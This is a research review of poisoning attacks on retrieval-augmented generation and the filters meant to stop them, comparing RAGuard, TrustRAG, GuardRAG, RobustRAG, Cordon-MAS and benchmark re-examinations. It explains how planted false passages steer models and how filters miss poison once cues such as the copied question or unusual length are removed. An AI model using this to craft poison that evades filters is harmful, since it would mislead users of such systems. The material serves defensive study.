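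A language model may not discount unreliable sources on its own. Chen and colleagues tested GPT-5 by adding pages from an unknown news site they controlled to its search results, then asking about two news events. In the first answer, GPT-5 cited the false page alongside reputable sources and repeated an invented legal detail. In the second, it gave more weight to the false page's account of a plane crash than to a Reuters report, partly because the page cited invented official bulletins. Two examples don't show how often this happens, but they are a reason to assess sources before passing them to the model.

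Trusting whole websites can let in poisoned text when outsiders can post on them, as the scammers in the Dark Sourcery campaigns did on government and university sites. Strict source rules can also exclude honest new sources, especially on niche subjects that no established site covers.

Permissions are a simpler control for a company's private files, since an outsider who can't get text into the corpus can't poison it. But they do not stop a malicious employee, and some internal collections include text written by outsiders, such as the customer-service records Ben-Tov and Sharif mention.

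## Tests of filters on the retrieved passages

An operator can stop a poisoned passage after the retriever returns it by checking the top results before the language model reads them. The filter has only ten or so passages to compare, and it can use the user's question, which a filter on new documents cannot. In tests, some of these filters remove nearly all the poisoned passages when an attacker plants several similar ones for one question, but they are much less effective against a single well-written passage.

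### Rewording and retrieving more passages

Chen and colleagues tested several lightweight defenses against MIRAGE, their attack that uses one readable false document. The language-model detector that caught only 2.6% of these documents would probably do no better after retrieval, because it evaluates each document separately and the text would be the same. The table shows results for the other defenses on the single-fact biomedical test.

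| Measure | False document retrieved | False answers when retrieved | False answers over all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (5 documents retrieved) | 75.7% | 78.3% | 59.3% |
| Reword the question | 74.3% | 75.1% | 55.8% |
| Reword the retrieved documents | 75.7% | 74.4% | 56.3% |
| Warn the language model about suspicious documents | 75.7% | 73.1% | 55.3% |
| Retrieve 10 documents | 85.9% | 68.1% | 58.5% |
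| Retrieve 20 documents | 95.1% | 62.8% | 59.7% |

Rewording a document can break up garbled strings or hidden commands, but an accurate paraphrase keeps the false claim. The warning to the model was to ignore embedded instructions and distrust odd formatting, but MIRAGE's documents have neither.

Retrieving more documents barely changed the overall rate of false answers, because a longer list dilutes the false document but is also more likely to include it. The black-box version of PoisonedRAG showed the same pattern, producing false answers to 39% of all questions with five documents and 40% with 20. A longer list helps more when the false document always ranks near the top, as it did in Zou and colleagues' test on HotpotQA.

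### Judging passages one at a time

*Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) proposes a filter called RAGuard that scores each passage separately. It retrieves 15 passages instead of five, splits each into two parts and measures the perplexity of both. RAGuard removes a passage if either part is unusually hard to predict, if the two parts differ unusually in predictability, or if the passage matches the question suspiciously well. The perplexity tests are meant to catch passages that are only partly unnatural, which an average over the whole text can miss. Each cutoff is set at the most extreme 2.5% of scores from 1,000 random passages in the corpus. The language model then reads the best five of the remaining passages.

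With five PoisonedRAG passages per question, RAGuard removed 96% of the poisoned passages on Natural Questions, 92% on MS MARCO and 94% on HotpotQA. It also wrongly removed 3%, 4% and 10% of the clean passages, respectively. The system answered at least 97% of the questions correctly with RAGuard, compared with none without a defense.

These would be excellent results, but they conflict with other figures in the same paper. RAGuard removes a passage if any of its tests flags it, so dropping a test cannot increase the number of honest passages it removes. Yet when Cheng and colleagues dropped the test for whether part of a passage is hard to predict, the share of honest passages removed on Natural Questions rose from 3% to 40%.

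As described, the similarity test would remove every retrieved passage, yet it reportedly removed only 5% of the unpoisoned ones when used alone. The cutoff marks off the top 2.5% of passages by score, or about 67,000 in a corpus of 2.7 million, and the 15 best matches for a question should all be among them. Either the experiments used a different rule from the one in the paper or some of the figures are wrong.

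The paper also reports two adaptive attacks, in which GPT-4 or human writers rephrased the poisoned passages to look more natural. RAGuard still removed at least 92% of them on each of the five collections. These tests are fairly mild because the attackers did not tune the text against RAGuard's scores.

### Looking for suspicious clusters

Passages planted for the same question usually support the same false answer, so they tend to resemble one another. Several filters look for such groups. TrustRAG clusters the retrieved passages by their embeddings and shared wording, then removes the clusters that seem malicious. Cheng and colleagues found that it removed 94% of PoisonedRAG's passages on Natural Questions, but also 55% of the honest ones, and the system answered only 56% of the questions correctly. Even without an attack, it removed 21% of the honest passages. Cheng and colleagues developed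 a competing filter, and their paper has the inconsistencies described above, so these figures are weak evidence of how TrustRAG performs.

A second test suggests that filters like TrustRAG do little against a single planted document, which gives them no suspicious group to find. In *Cordon-MAS*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) planted one document per question, using the approach of Hu and colleagues' Confundo attack. Across five collections, the attack succeeded on 27.5% of questions with no defense and 26.0% with TrustRAG. Yu and colleagues also describe RAGDefender, which filters the retrieved passages with lightweight machine-learning methods to avoid extra calls to a language model.

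### GuardRAG

*GuardRAG* (Jiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed results for this approach. Its filter starts with ten retrieved passages instead of five and drops near-duplicates. It then measures the distance from each passage's embedding to its nearest neighbor and sorts these distances. The largest jump in the sorted list should separate tightly packed passages from the rest, so the filter uses the midpoint of that jump as the distance limit for forming clusters.

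In one example, the question was what title a football statistics body gave Kasper Schmeichel's father in 1992. The five planted passages all gave the same wrong title, and each was 0.32 to 0.36 from its nearest neighbor. The next smallest distance was 0.61, so the limit was 0.49. The planted passages formed one cluster, and the other five passages stayed separate.

GuardRAG then gives each cluster *C* a suspicion score:

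$$S(C)=\cos(q,\mu)\cdot\log(|C|+1)\cdot\frac{1}{\sigma+\epsilon}$$

Here *q* is the question's embedding, *μ* is the center of the cluster, |*C*| is the number of passages in it and *σ* is their average distance from the center. The small constant *ε* prevents division by zero. A cluster scores high if it is relevant to the question, large and tightly packed. GuardRAG removes the highest-scoring cluster among those with at least three passages, and the language model answers from the remaining passages. The filter needs no training and no extra calls to a language model.

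The table shows results for 100 questions from each collection, with five planted passages per question. Attack success is averaged over six language models, from Llama-2-7B to GPT-5.

| Attack | Collection | Attack success with GuardRAG | Poisoned passages removed | Honest passages removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | Natural Questions | 0.8% | 100% | 6% |
| | HotpotQA | 4.0% | 100% | 3% |
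| | MS MARCO | 8.0% | 95% | 10% |
| PoisonedRAG, white-box | Natural Questions | 5.7% | 98% | 2% |
| | HotpotQA | 6.0% | 99% | 1% |
| | MS MARCO | 16.2% | 87% | 8% |

Jiao and colleagues give undefended results for only two of the six models. On Natural Questions, the black-box attack succeeded on 40% of questions with GPT-4o and 80% with Llama-2-13B. GuardRAG reduced these rates to 0% and 2%. The undefended systems also read ten passages, so the improvement comes from the filtering, not from reading more passages. In a separate test on HotpotQA with three planted passages and no filter, retrieving ten passages instead of five lowered attack success only from 76% to 74%.

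They also tested two adaptive attacks on HotpotQA with Llama-2-13B. In the first, the attacker made the planted passages less alike. GuardRAG still removed 99% of them, and the attack succeeded on 6% of questions, compared with 76% without a defense. In the second, the attacker used feedback from GuardRAG to build the passages. The filter then removed 72% of them, and the attack succeeded on 23% of questions, compared with 77% without a defense. GuardRAG therefore still prevented most of the damage, but the 0.8% in the main test understates the risk from an attacker who adapts to the filter.

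### When honest passages form the cluster

GuardRAG removes only clusters of three or more passages, so its results concern coordinated poisoning. A lone planted passage can't form such a cluster unless unpoisoned passages join it. Jiao and colleagues acknowledge that the pattern may be too weak to detect when the retriever returns few poisoned passages. ToxicRAG, MIRAGE and Confundo can all work with one planted text, a case GuardRAG's tests do not cover.

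The filter could even make matters worse, because it has no minimum suspicion score and always removes a cluster if one is large enough. If the retriever returned one poisoned passage and three unpoisoned ones that closely agreed, GuardRAG might delete the three and keep the poisoned one.

Honest passages can easily form a cluster. In tests without any poison, GuardRAG removed 11% of the passages from ordinary search results, and the system answered 90% of questions correctly. When the researchers added differently worded passages supporting the correct answer, GuardRAG removed 36% of the passages and accuracy fell to 72%. Searches on subjects that many reliable pages cover in similar terms would retrieve similar sets of passages. Good coverage makes it harder for a poisoned passage to rank, but also makes this filter more likely to discard good evidence.

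Honest and poisoned passages can also fall in the same cluster. For a question about which county Macungie, Pennsylvania, is in, GuardRAG grouped five planted passages with four honest ones and removed all nine, leaving only a page of apartment listings. The language model still gave the right answer, presumably from its training, but it no longer had a source for it.

### Answering from each passage separately

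*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes RobustRAG, which keeps all the passages but limits the influence of each one. The language model answers the question from each passage separately, and says that it doesn't know if the passage doesn't help. One poisoned passage can therefore corrupt only one of the answers that RobustRAG then combines.

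For multiple-choice questions, combining the answers is a simple vote. Suppose the system retrieves ten passages and an attacker controls one. If six of the nine honest passages lead to answer A and two lead to B, the poisoned passage can at most give B a third vote, and A still wins. In general, the leading answer is safe if

$$v_1-v_2>k'$$

where *v₁* and *v₂* are the votes that the honest passages give the top two answers, and *k′* is the number of poisoned passages.

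Free-text answers are harder to count, because "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" give the same answer in different words. One version of RobustRAG extracts keywords from each answer, counts how many answers contain each keyword, and discards the rare ones. The language model then writes a final answer from the remaining keywords without seeing the passages. A second version has the model predict the next word separately from each passage, then adds up the probabilities to choose the word.

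Both versions allow a mathematical guarantee, which Xiang and colleagues call certifiable robustness. In the keyword version, one poisoned passage can raise any keyword's count by at most one, so the researchers can work out which keywords will always be kept, which never will, and which the attacker could add. They then generate the final answer for every possible combination. If all these answers are correct, no single poisoned passage can make the system answer that question wrongly, whatever the passage says and wherever it ranks. This holds even if the attacker knows exactly how the defense works.

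The table shows how often this was the case when Llama-2-7B received ten passages, one of them poisoned. The researchers used 100 questions from each set and retrieved the passages with Google Search. RealtimeQA is a set of questions about recent news.

| Questions | Method | Accuracy without a defense or attack | Accuracy with RobustRAG, no attack | Guaranteed accuracy with one poisoned passage |
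|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA, multiple choice | Vote | 79% | 78% | 69% |
| RealtimeQA, short answers | Keywords | 61% | 64% | 34% |
| | Next word | 61% | 61% | 31% |
| Natural Questions | Keywords | 57% | 56% | 31% |
| | Next word | 57% | 53% | 36% |

With this model, the defense lowered ordinary accuracy on these questions by at most four percentage points. Another model's accuracy fell by seven points in one test. The quality of generated biographies, scored out of 100, fell by between 1 and 15 points, depending on the model and the version of RobustRAG. RobustRAG took between 1.2 and 3.7 times as long to answer.

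On Natural Questions, the keyword version answered 56 of the 100 questions correctly without an attack, but could guarantee a correct answer under attack for only 31. The other 25 answers might not survive an attack. An operator also can't calculate the guarantee for a live question, because the calculation needs the correct answer and a set of passages known to be unpoisoned. The guarantee is therefore a way to score a defense on a benchmark, and a cleverer attack can't invalidate that score.

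The guaranteed accuracy fell as the number of poisoned passages rose, and reached zero when five of the ten were poisoned. Xiang and colleagues point out that even a person could not get the right answer from the passages alone unless the useful honest passages outnumbered the poisoned ones. RobustRAG therefore cannot guarantee accuracy in a data void, where the retriever may find no useful honest passages.

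Actual attacks did less damage than the worst case allows. With Llama-2-7B on Natural Questions, one PoisonedRAG passage succeeded on 38% of questions without a defense, 9% with RobustRAG's keyword version and 5% with its next-word version. In Yu and colleagues' test with one Confundo-style document, RobustRAG only cut attack success from 27.5% to 14.3%.

### Comparing the filters under heavier poisoning

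Jiao and colleagues also tested RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG, which checks the passages for contradictions and considers their reliability. The table shows attack success on Natural Questions with three or five PoisonedRAG passages among ten candidates.

| Defense | GPT-4o, 3 planted | GPT-4o, 5 planted | Llama-2-13B, 3 planted | Llama-2-13B, 5 planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 40% | 68% | 80% |
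| RobustRAG | 24% | 30% | 30% | 76% |
| ReliabilityRAG | 14% | 37% | 14% | 30% |
| GuardRAG | 0% | 0% | 4% | 2% |

RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG both helped Llama-2-13B greatly against three planted passages. With five, half of the candidates were poisoned, and RobustRAG helped this model little, as its theory predicts. The benefit for GPT-4o was smaller and less consistent. On HotpotQA with five planted passages, the attack succeeded more often with ReliabilityRAG (46%) than with no defense (30%).

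GuardRAG did best in every column, but its developers ran the comparison, and the attacks planted three or more similar passages, which GuardRAG was designed to find. A comparison with one planted passage might rank the defenses differently.

### Checking claims against other passages

An operator could also prompt the language model itself to check the passages for contradictions and ignore suspicious information. When Yu and colleagues tried this on two of their collections, it lowered attack success from 34% to 24%. In some of the attacks that still succeeded, the model's reasoning mentioned the contradiction, but its output still endorsed the false claim.

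Their own defense, Cordon-MAS, gives the model that writes the answer only approved claims, not the passages themselves. One component reduces each passage to short factual claims, and another rejects claims that would change the answer a lot but have little support from other documents. On average, attack success with one planted document fell from 27.5% to 2.1%, but the result was unstable. On a collection of scientific claims, attack success was 2.0% for one sample of questions and 26.5% for another.

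Some of Cordon-MAS's protection comes from declining to answer. Without an attack, it answered only 60% of the questions. Its answers were right more often than the undefended system's, but it correctly answered only about 49% of all questions, compared with 53% without the defense. Users who prefer no answer to a wrong one might still choose it.

Cordon-MAS is weakest against planted documents that support one another. In an adaptive test with such documents, 70% of the false claims passed its check against other documents. GuardRAG has nearly the opposite weakness, because it treats close agreement as a warning sign, while Cordon-MAS and RobustRAG treat it as evidence that a claim is true. Passages may agree because they are accurate or because one person wrote them all, so either interpretation can be wrong. Yu and colleagues conclude that the text of the passages can't show which explanation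 is right when an attacker controls enough of them, and that a defense then needs outside information, such as who published each document.

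## Re-examinations of the defense results

Most published results for filters come from the filters' own developers, who also chose the poisoned passages for their tests. Tran and colleagues describe research on RAG attacks as fragmented across attackers' goals, threat models and types of defense, so one group's figures are hard to compare with another's. Two studies have each compared several defenses on the same tests. In October 2026, Kumar and Sahaym examined whether filters detect poison in general or only the way researchers usually write it. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, ran seven defenses against 13 attacks. Both studies suggest that some of the reported protection depends on features that a real attacker's text does not need to have.

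### A good ranking with a useless threshold

Many filters give each passage a suspicion score and remove those above a threshold. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well the scores separate poison from honest text, whatever the threshold. It is the probability that a random poisoned passage scores higher than a random honest one, with ties counting as half:

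$$\text{AUROC}=P(s_{\text{poison}}>s_{\text{honest}})+\tfrac{1}{2}P(s_{\text{poison}}=s_{\text{honest}})$$

A value of 1 means that every poisoned passage outscores every honest one, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

Suppose an operator tests a filter on four poisoned and five honest passages and sets the threshold at 0.5. An attacker then writes four new passages in a different style.

| Passages | Suspicion scores |
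|---|---|
| Honest | 0.01, 0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.22 |
| Poisoned, in the operator's test | 0.90, 0.95, 0.97, 0.99 |
| Poisoned, in the new style | 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.40 |

In the operator's test, which uses the old poison, AUROC is 1 and the filter makes no mistakes. On the new poison, AUROC is still 0.95, because the poisoned passage scores higher than the honest one in 19 of the 20 possible pairs. But all four new poisoned passages score below the filter's threshold of 0.5, so it misses every one. A threshold of 0.23 would catch three of them and remove no honest text, but an operator who has seen only the old poison has no obvious reason to lower the threshold.

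### Test passages that contain the question

PoisonedRAG's released code puts the target question at the start of every planted passage, but the downloadable set of passages leaves it out. Researchers who use the code therefore test their filters on different text than researchers who use the download. Kumar and Sahaym checked what 21 published evaluations had used.

| Poisoned passages in the test | Evaluations |
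|---|---|
| Contained the target question word for word | 8 |
| Had an unusual length or repeated the same text | 5 |
| Had neither feature | 2 |
| Impossible to determine from the published material | 6 |

The evaluations of TrustRAG and RAGDefender are among the eight, and RAGuard's is among the six. The tests of RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG used repeated text. In the test of another detector, D-SCAN, every honest passage had 100 words and the poisoned ones had 119 to 162, so a program that only counted words would have reached an AUROC of 0.999.

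Twelve of the 21 evaluations gave no false-positive rate at the threshold they used, and only one gave a ranking measure such as AUROC. Some developers had already noticed the problem with including the question in the passages. The TRIS and TriShieldRAG papers report that a filter in these layered defenses failed when the question was removed. The TrustRAG paper describes passages without the question as the standard setting, but the released code adds the question.

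To measure the effect of including the question in poisoned passages, Kumar and Sahaym deleted it from PoisonedRAG's passages for Natural Questions and changed nothing else. They searched a corpus of about 24,300 documents with MiniLM and gave each filter the same ten candidates per question. The retriever returned 99% of the poisoned passages when they contained the question and 93% after it was deleted. In the table, the miss rate is the share of retrieved poisoned passages that a filter let through.

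| Filter | Miss rate with the question | Miss rate without it | Honest passages removed, with / without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 100% | 100% | 0.5% / 0.5% |
| RAGuard | 19% | 76% | 6.5% / 6.1% |
| TrustRAG, clustering stage | 0% | 7% | 15% / 15% |
| RAGDefender | 5% | 17% | 2.5% / 12% |
| Near-duplicate filter | 68% | 99% | 0.5% / 0.9% |
| Contradiction check based on ReliabilityRAG | 94% | 87% | 46% / 39% |
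| Simple check for the question's words | 0% | 88% | 2.5% / 2.3% |

RAGuard's AUROC fell from 0.953 to 0.758, so its ranking got worse as well as its decisions. About 71% of all planted passages would now reach the language model, up from 19%. The copied question had probably made the planted passages easy for RAGuard's similarity test to catch.

The last row is a reference check that does little more than look for the question in the passage. When the passage contained the question, no published filter in the table beat this check on both measures. A filter can therefore do very well on the usual test passages by detecting only the question in them.

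This matters most for attackers who have to guess what users will ask, because they are unlikely to match most users' exact wording. But the experiment does not fully represent such attackers, because the remaining text still answers a question the attacker knew.

### Filters that look for groups

TrustRAG and RAGDefender, which look for groups of similar passages, lost much less than RAGuard because PoisonedRAG's five passages per question stay similar to each other even without the question. The result is therefore weak evidence about how well these defenses work against a single planted passage. TrustRAG did little against one in Yu and colleagues' test.

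Kumar and Sahaym also ran the released code of both filters, so errors in their own versions could not affect these results. With five clean and five poisoned candidates, TrustRAG removed 99.6% of the poison with the question and 98.0% without it. RAGDefender removed 88% and 83%, respectively.

They then gave the filters only the Contriever retriever's top five candidates. With the question, an average of 4.8 of the five were poisoned. TrustRAG removed 99% of these, but for 84 of the 100 questions it removed every passage, leaving the language model with no retrieved text. Without the question, an average of 2.4 of the five were poisoned and TrustRAG removed 85% of these, which left 0.36 poisoned passages per question, compared with 0.05 with the question. RAGDefender's removal rate was also lower without the question (60%, compared with 71%), but it left fewer poisoned passages per question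 (0.97, compared with 1.37) because fewer had reached the top five.

### When length gives the poison away

In a medical collection, the poisoned passages were so much shorter than the legitimate abstracts that word count alone separated the two perfectly, and several filters caught every poisoned passage. When Kumar and Sahaym removed the difference in length, TrustRAG's clustering stage missed 83% of the poisoned passages.

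A scorer they trained themselves missed 98.6% of the poison, although its AUROC was still 0.953. With a threshold that removed 5% of honest passages, it would have missed 32%. As in the numerical example, the ranking was still useful, but the threshold was far too high. The scorer had learned to treat short passages as suspicious, so it gave longer poison low scores. A different type of model with the same inputs missed none, so not every trained scorer fails this way.

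An operator can partly repair such a failure by setting the threshold from the scores of honest passages. In one version of the medical test, this reduced the scorer's miss rate from 98% to 75% but removed another 1.5% of honest passages. Resetting the threshold barely helped when the poison had neither the question nor an unusual length, because the scorer's AUROC was then close to 0.5. Removing those two features also made the attack less effective, since the retriever returned only 18% of the altered medical passages. It still returned 69% of the altered passages in the financial collection and 50% in the legal collection.

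The feature that mattered most to the scorer differed between collections. On financial documents, deleting the question raised the scorer's miss rate by 42 percentage points, while removing the length difference raised it by one point. On medical documents, deleting the question raised the miss rate by one point, while removing the length difference raised it by 98. A researcher who ran only one of these checks could easily mistake a vulnerable filter for a robust one.

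### Limits of the re-examination

Kumar and Sahaym propose two numbers for judging a set of test passages before running any filter. One is the share of poisoned passages that contain the exact question. The other is the share of poisoned passages whose length falls within the middle 90% of the lengths of honest passages. They argue that these numbers predict which collections will produce near-perfect results. Four collections are too few to establish this, and the prediction was wrong for 40 of 90 combinations of collection, attack and filter. Researchers can use the numbers to spot a test that may be too easy, but not to predict how a particular filter will perform.

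The experiments were also small, with 21,000 to 34,000 documents and 40 test questions per collection. The main tests used one retriever without a reranker. The researchers expect that fewer than 93% of the shortened passages would rank in a corpus of millions. Except on Natural Questions, they generated the poison themselves from published templates, so it may be easier to detect than the original attackers' text.

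The researchers rebuilt seven published defenses and ran the original code for only two. Their version of RAGuard sets its cutoffs from at most 200 honest passages that the retriever returned for other questions, while Cheng and colleagues describe using 1,000 random ones. RAGuard's performance may therefore fall by a different amount in the original system. Such details can matter a lot. An error in the researchers' early version of another filter, DRS, caused it to remove 94.5% of honest medical passages, compared with 3.5% after they corrected the code.

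They also designed an attack against their own scorer, and 97.7% of the retrieved poisoned passages got past it, so they do not recommend the scorer as a defense. RAGuard missed 90% of the same passages, while TrustRAG missed only 7% but removed 49% of the legitimate text. The attack was not designed to evade either of these filters, so an attacker who targeted them might do better. The comparison figures in this test are less reliable because the paper says the unaltered passages did not contain the question, yet RAGuard missed 16% of them, close to the 19% it missed when passages contained the question and far from the 76% it missed when they did not.

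### Thirteen attacks and seven defenses

The 2025 benchmark by Zhang and colleagues tested a wider range of attacks. Seven are meant to produce a chosen false answer, three to make the system refuse to answer, and three to make it refuse only when a trigger phrase appears. The system retrieved five passages with Contriever under cosine similarity, and GPT-4o mini wrote the answers. Each type of attack had 100 target questions per collection. Kumar and Sahaym count this benchmark among the eight evaluations whose passages contained the exact question.

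The table gives attack success rates on Natural Questions for four of the attacks. CorruptRAG comes from *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, and the table shows the version with more natural text.

| Defense | PoisonedRAG, black-box | CorruptRAG | Prompt injection | Refusal attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 88% | 94% | 87% |
| Reword the question | 62% | 83% | 93% | 97% |
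| Perplexity filter | 60% | 89% | 94% | 88% |
| Vector-length filter | 61% | 89% | 94% | 87% |
| InstructRAG | 57% | 62% | 41% | 0% |
| AstuteRAG | 58% | 69% | 42% | 1% |
| RobustRAG | 31% | 26% | 28% | 11% |
| TrustRAG | 5% | 4% | 3% | 1% |

InstructRAG prompts the language model to explain how the passages support its answer, and AstuteRAG combines the passages with the model's internal knowledge. Both nearly eliminated refusals, probably because the model could answer from its own knowledge instead, but they were much less effective against false answers.

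The vector-length filter was unlikely to work in this test because the retriever used cosine similarity, which ignores vector length. Its failure doesn't contradict Ben-Tov and Sharif's better results with dot-product scoring.

Zhang and colleagues write that attacks still succeeded more than half the time in most tests of InstructRAG and RobustRAG, but the success rates they report against RobustRAG are lower. On Natural Questions, the seven false-answer attacks succeeded 23% to 31% of the time against RobustRAG, compared with 51% to 97% without a defense.

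TrustRAG stopped the most attacks, but it also made the system less accurate. Under the seven false-answer attacks, it answered 68% to 72% of Natural Questions correctly, compared with 82% for the undefended system when there was no attack. On HotpotQA, accuracy was 56% to 61% with TrustRAG under attack and 92% for the undefended system without an attack. Nearly all the passages retrieved under these attacks were poisoned, so a filter could score well by removing everything. After filtering, TrustRAG lets the language model use its own knowledge, which may account for many of its correct answers.

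The benchmark also helps explain why other researchers have found lower success rates for PoisonedRAG than Zou and colleagues did. The attack's success rate rose from 62% to 84% when GPT-4.1, rather than GPT-4o mini, wrote the false text. Retrieval did not improve, so the stronger model evidently wrote more persuasive text. Testing a defense against unpersuasive false text may therefore overstate how well it works.

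### More correct passages in the corpus

Zhang and colleagues made two expanded versions of each collection, adding five correct passages per target question to one and 30 to the other. These additions enlarged the Natural Questions corpus by only about 0.02% and 0.1%, respectively, so the tests measure the effect of better coverage rather than corpus size. The table shows attack success without a defense.

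| Collection | Attack | Original corpus | 5 correct passages added | 30 correct passages added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | PoisonedRAG, black-box | 62% | 11% | 3% |
| | CorruptRAG | 88% | 50% | 20% |
| MS MARCO | PoisonedRAG, black-box | 81% | 30% | 8% |
| | CorruptRAG | 96% | 66% | 44% |

The added passages pushed poisoned ones out of the top five results and gave the language model correct information. Zhang and colleagues suggest that adding relevant content to a corpus could be a simple defense.

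But these passages were unusually strong competitors because each began with the exact target question. Ordinary web pages on the subject would probably rank lower. An operator could write similar passages for common questions, such as how to contact a company, but would have to guess users' questions, as an attacker does.

When coverage was good, TrustRAG reduced accuracy more than the attack did. In the Natural Questions corpus with 30 added passages per question, the system under the PoisonedRAG attack answered 89% of questions correctly without a defense and 73% with TrustRAG. In the corpus with five added passages per question, TrustRAG removed 94% of the unpoisoned text that the retriever returned under the same attack. Zhang and colleagues found that TrustRAG often deleted all the retrieved passages even when none was poisoned. As in the tests of GuardRAG, the correct passages were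 probably similar enough to look like a coordinated group.

### Other retrieval settings and system designs

The benchmark compares scoring rules more cleanly than tests of different retrievers do, because it keeps the retriever the same. With Contriever on Natural Questions, switching from cosine similarity to dot-product scoring raised the success rates of two trigger-based attacks, Phantom from 0% to 97% and BadRAG from 35% to 81%. Cosine scoring therefore protected substantially against these two attacks, although most of the others still worked well.

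Zhang and colleagues also took poisoned text written for a simple RAG system and tested it on six more elaborate designs. It still worked on many of them. One design, FLARE, resisted it well because it searches only when the language model is unsure of its answer. That may not help with questions about recent news or obscure subjects, where the model needs to search.

Attacks were less successful in conversations with several turns, where the system rewrote the user's last question using the earlier ones. The researchers attribute this to the rewriting, which changes what the retriever returns. Systems that retrieve images with text, and agents that retrieve solutions to earlier tasks, remained vulnerable.

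### What an evaluation should report

Kumar and Sahaym propose six reporting rules, which in plain terms ask for:

- A description of the poisoned passages exactly as they enter the corpus, including how often they contain the user's question and how their lengths compare with those of honest passages.
- Results after removing at least two such features separately, even if one removal makes no difference.
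- The miss rate and false-positive rate at the threshold an operator would use, alongside AUROC.
- The number of different scores the filter produces. In 12 of their 26 tests, three ways of setting the threshold led to the same decision on every passage, so the tests could not show which was best.
- Comparisons between filters at the same false-positive rate. They do not count a filter as a detector if it misses no poison but removes more than half of the honest passages.
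- For any attack that evades a filter, the share of planted passages that the retriever still returns, and whether the false claim is still in them.

A test should also include a single planted passage as well as a group, an attacker who doesn't know the user's exact question, and an attack designed for the defense. TrustRAG's results show why researchers need to measure the accuracy of answers with and without an attack, on both well-covered and poorly covered subjects. A basic description of the test passages takes little work because it requires only the poisoned passages, their target questions and the honest corpus. Kumar and Sahaym have released a script that produces this description without running a filter.
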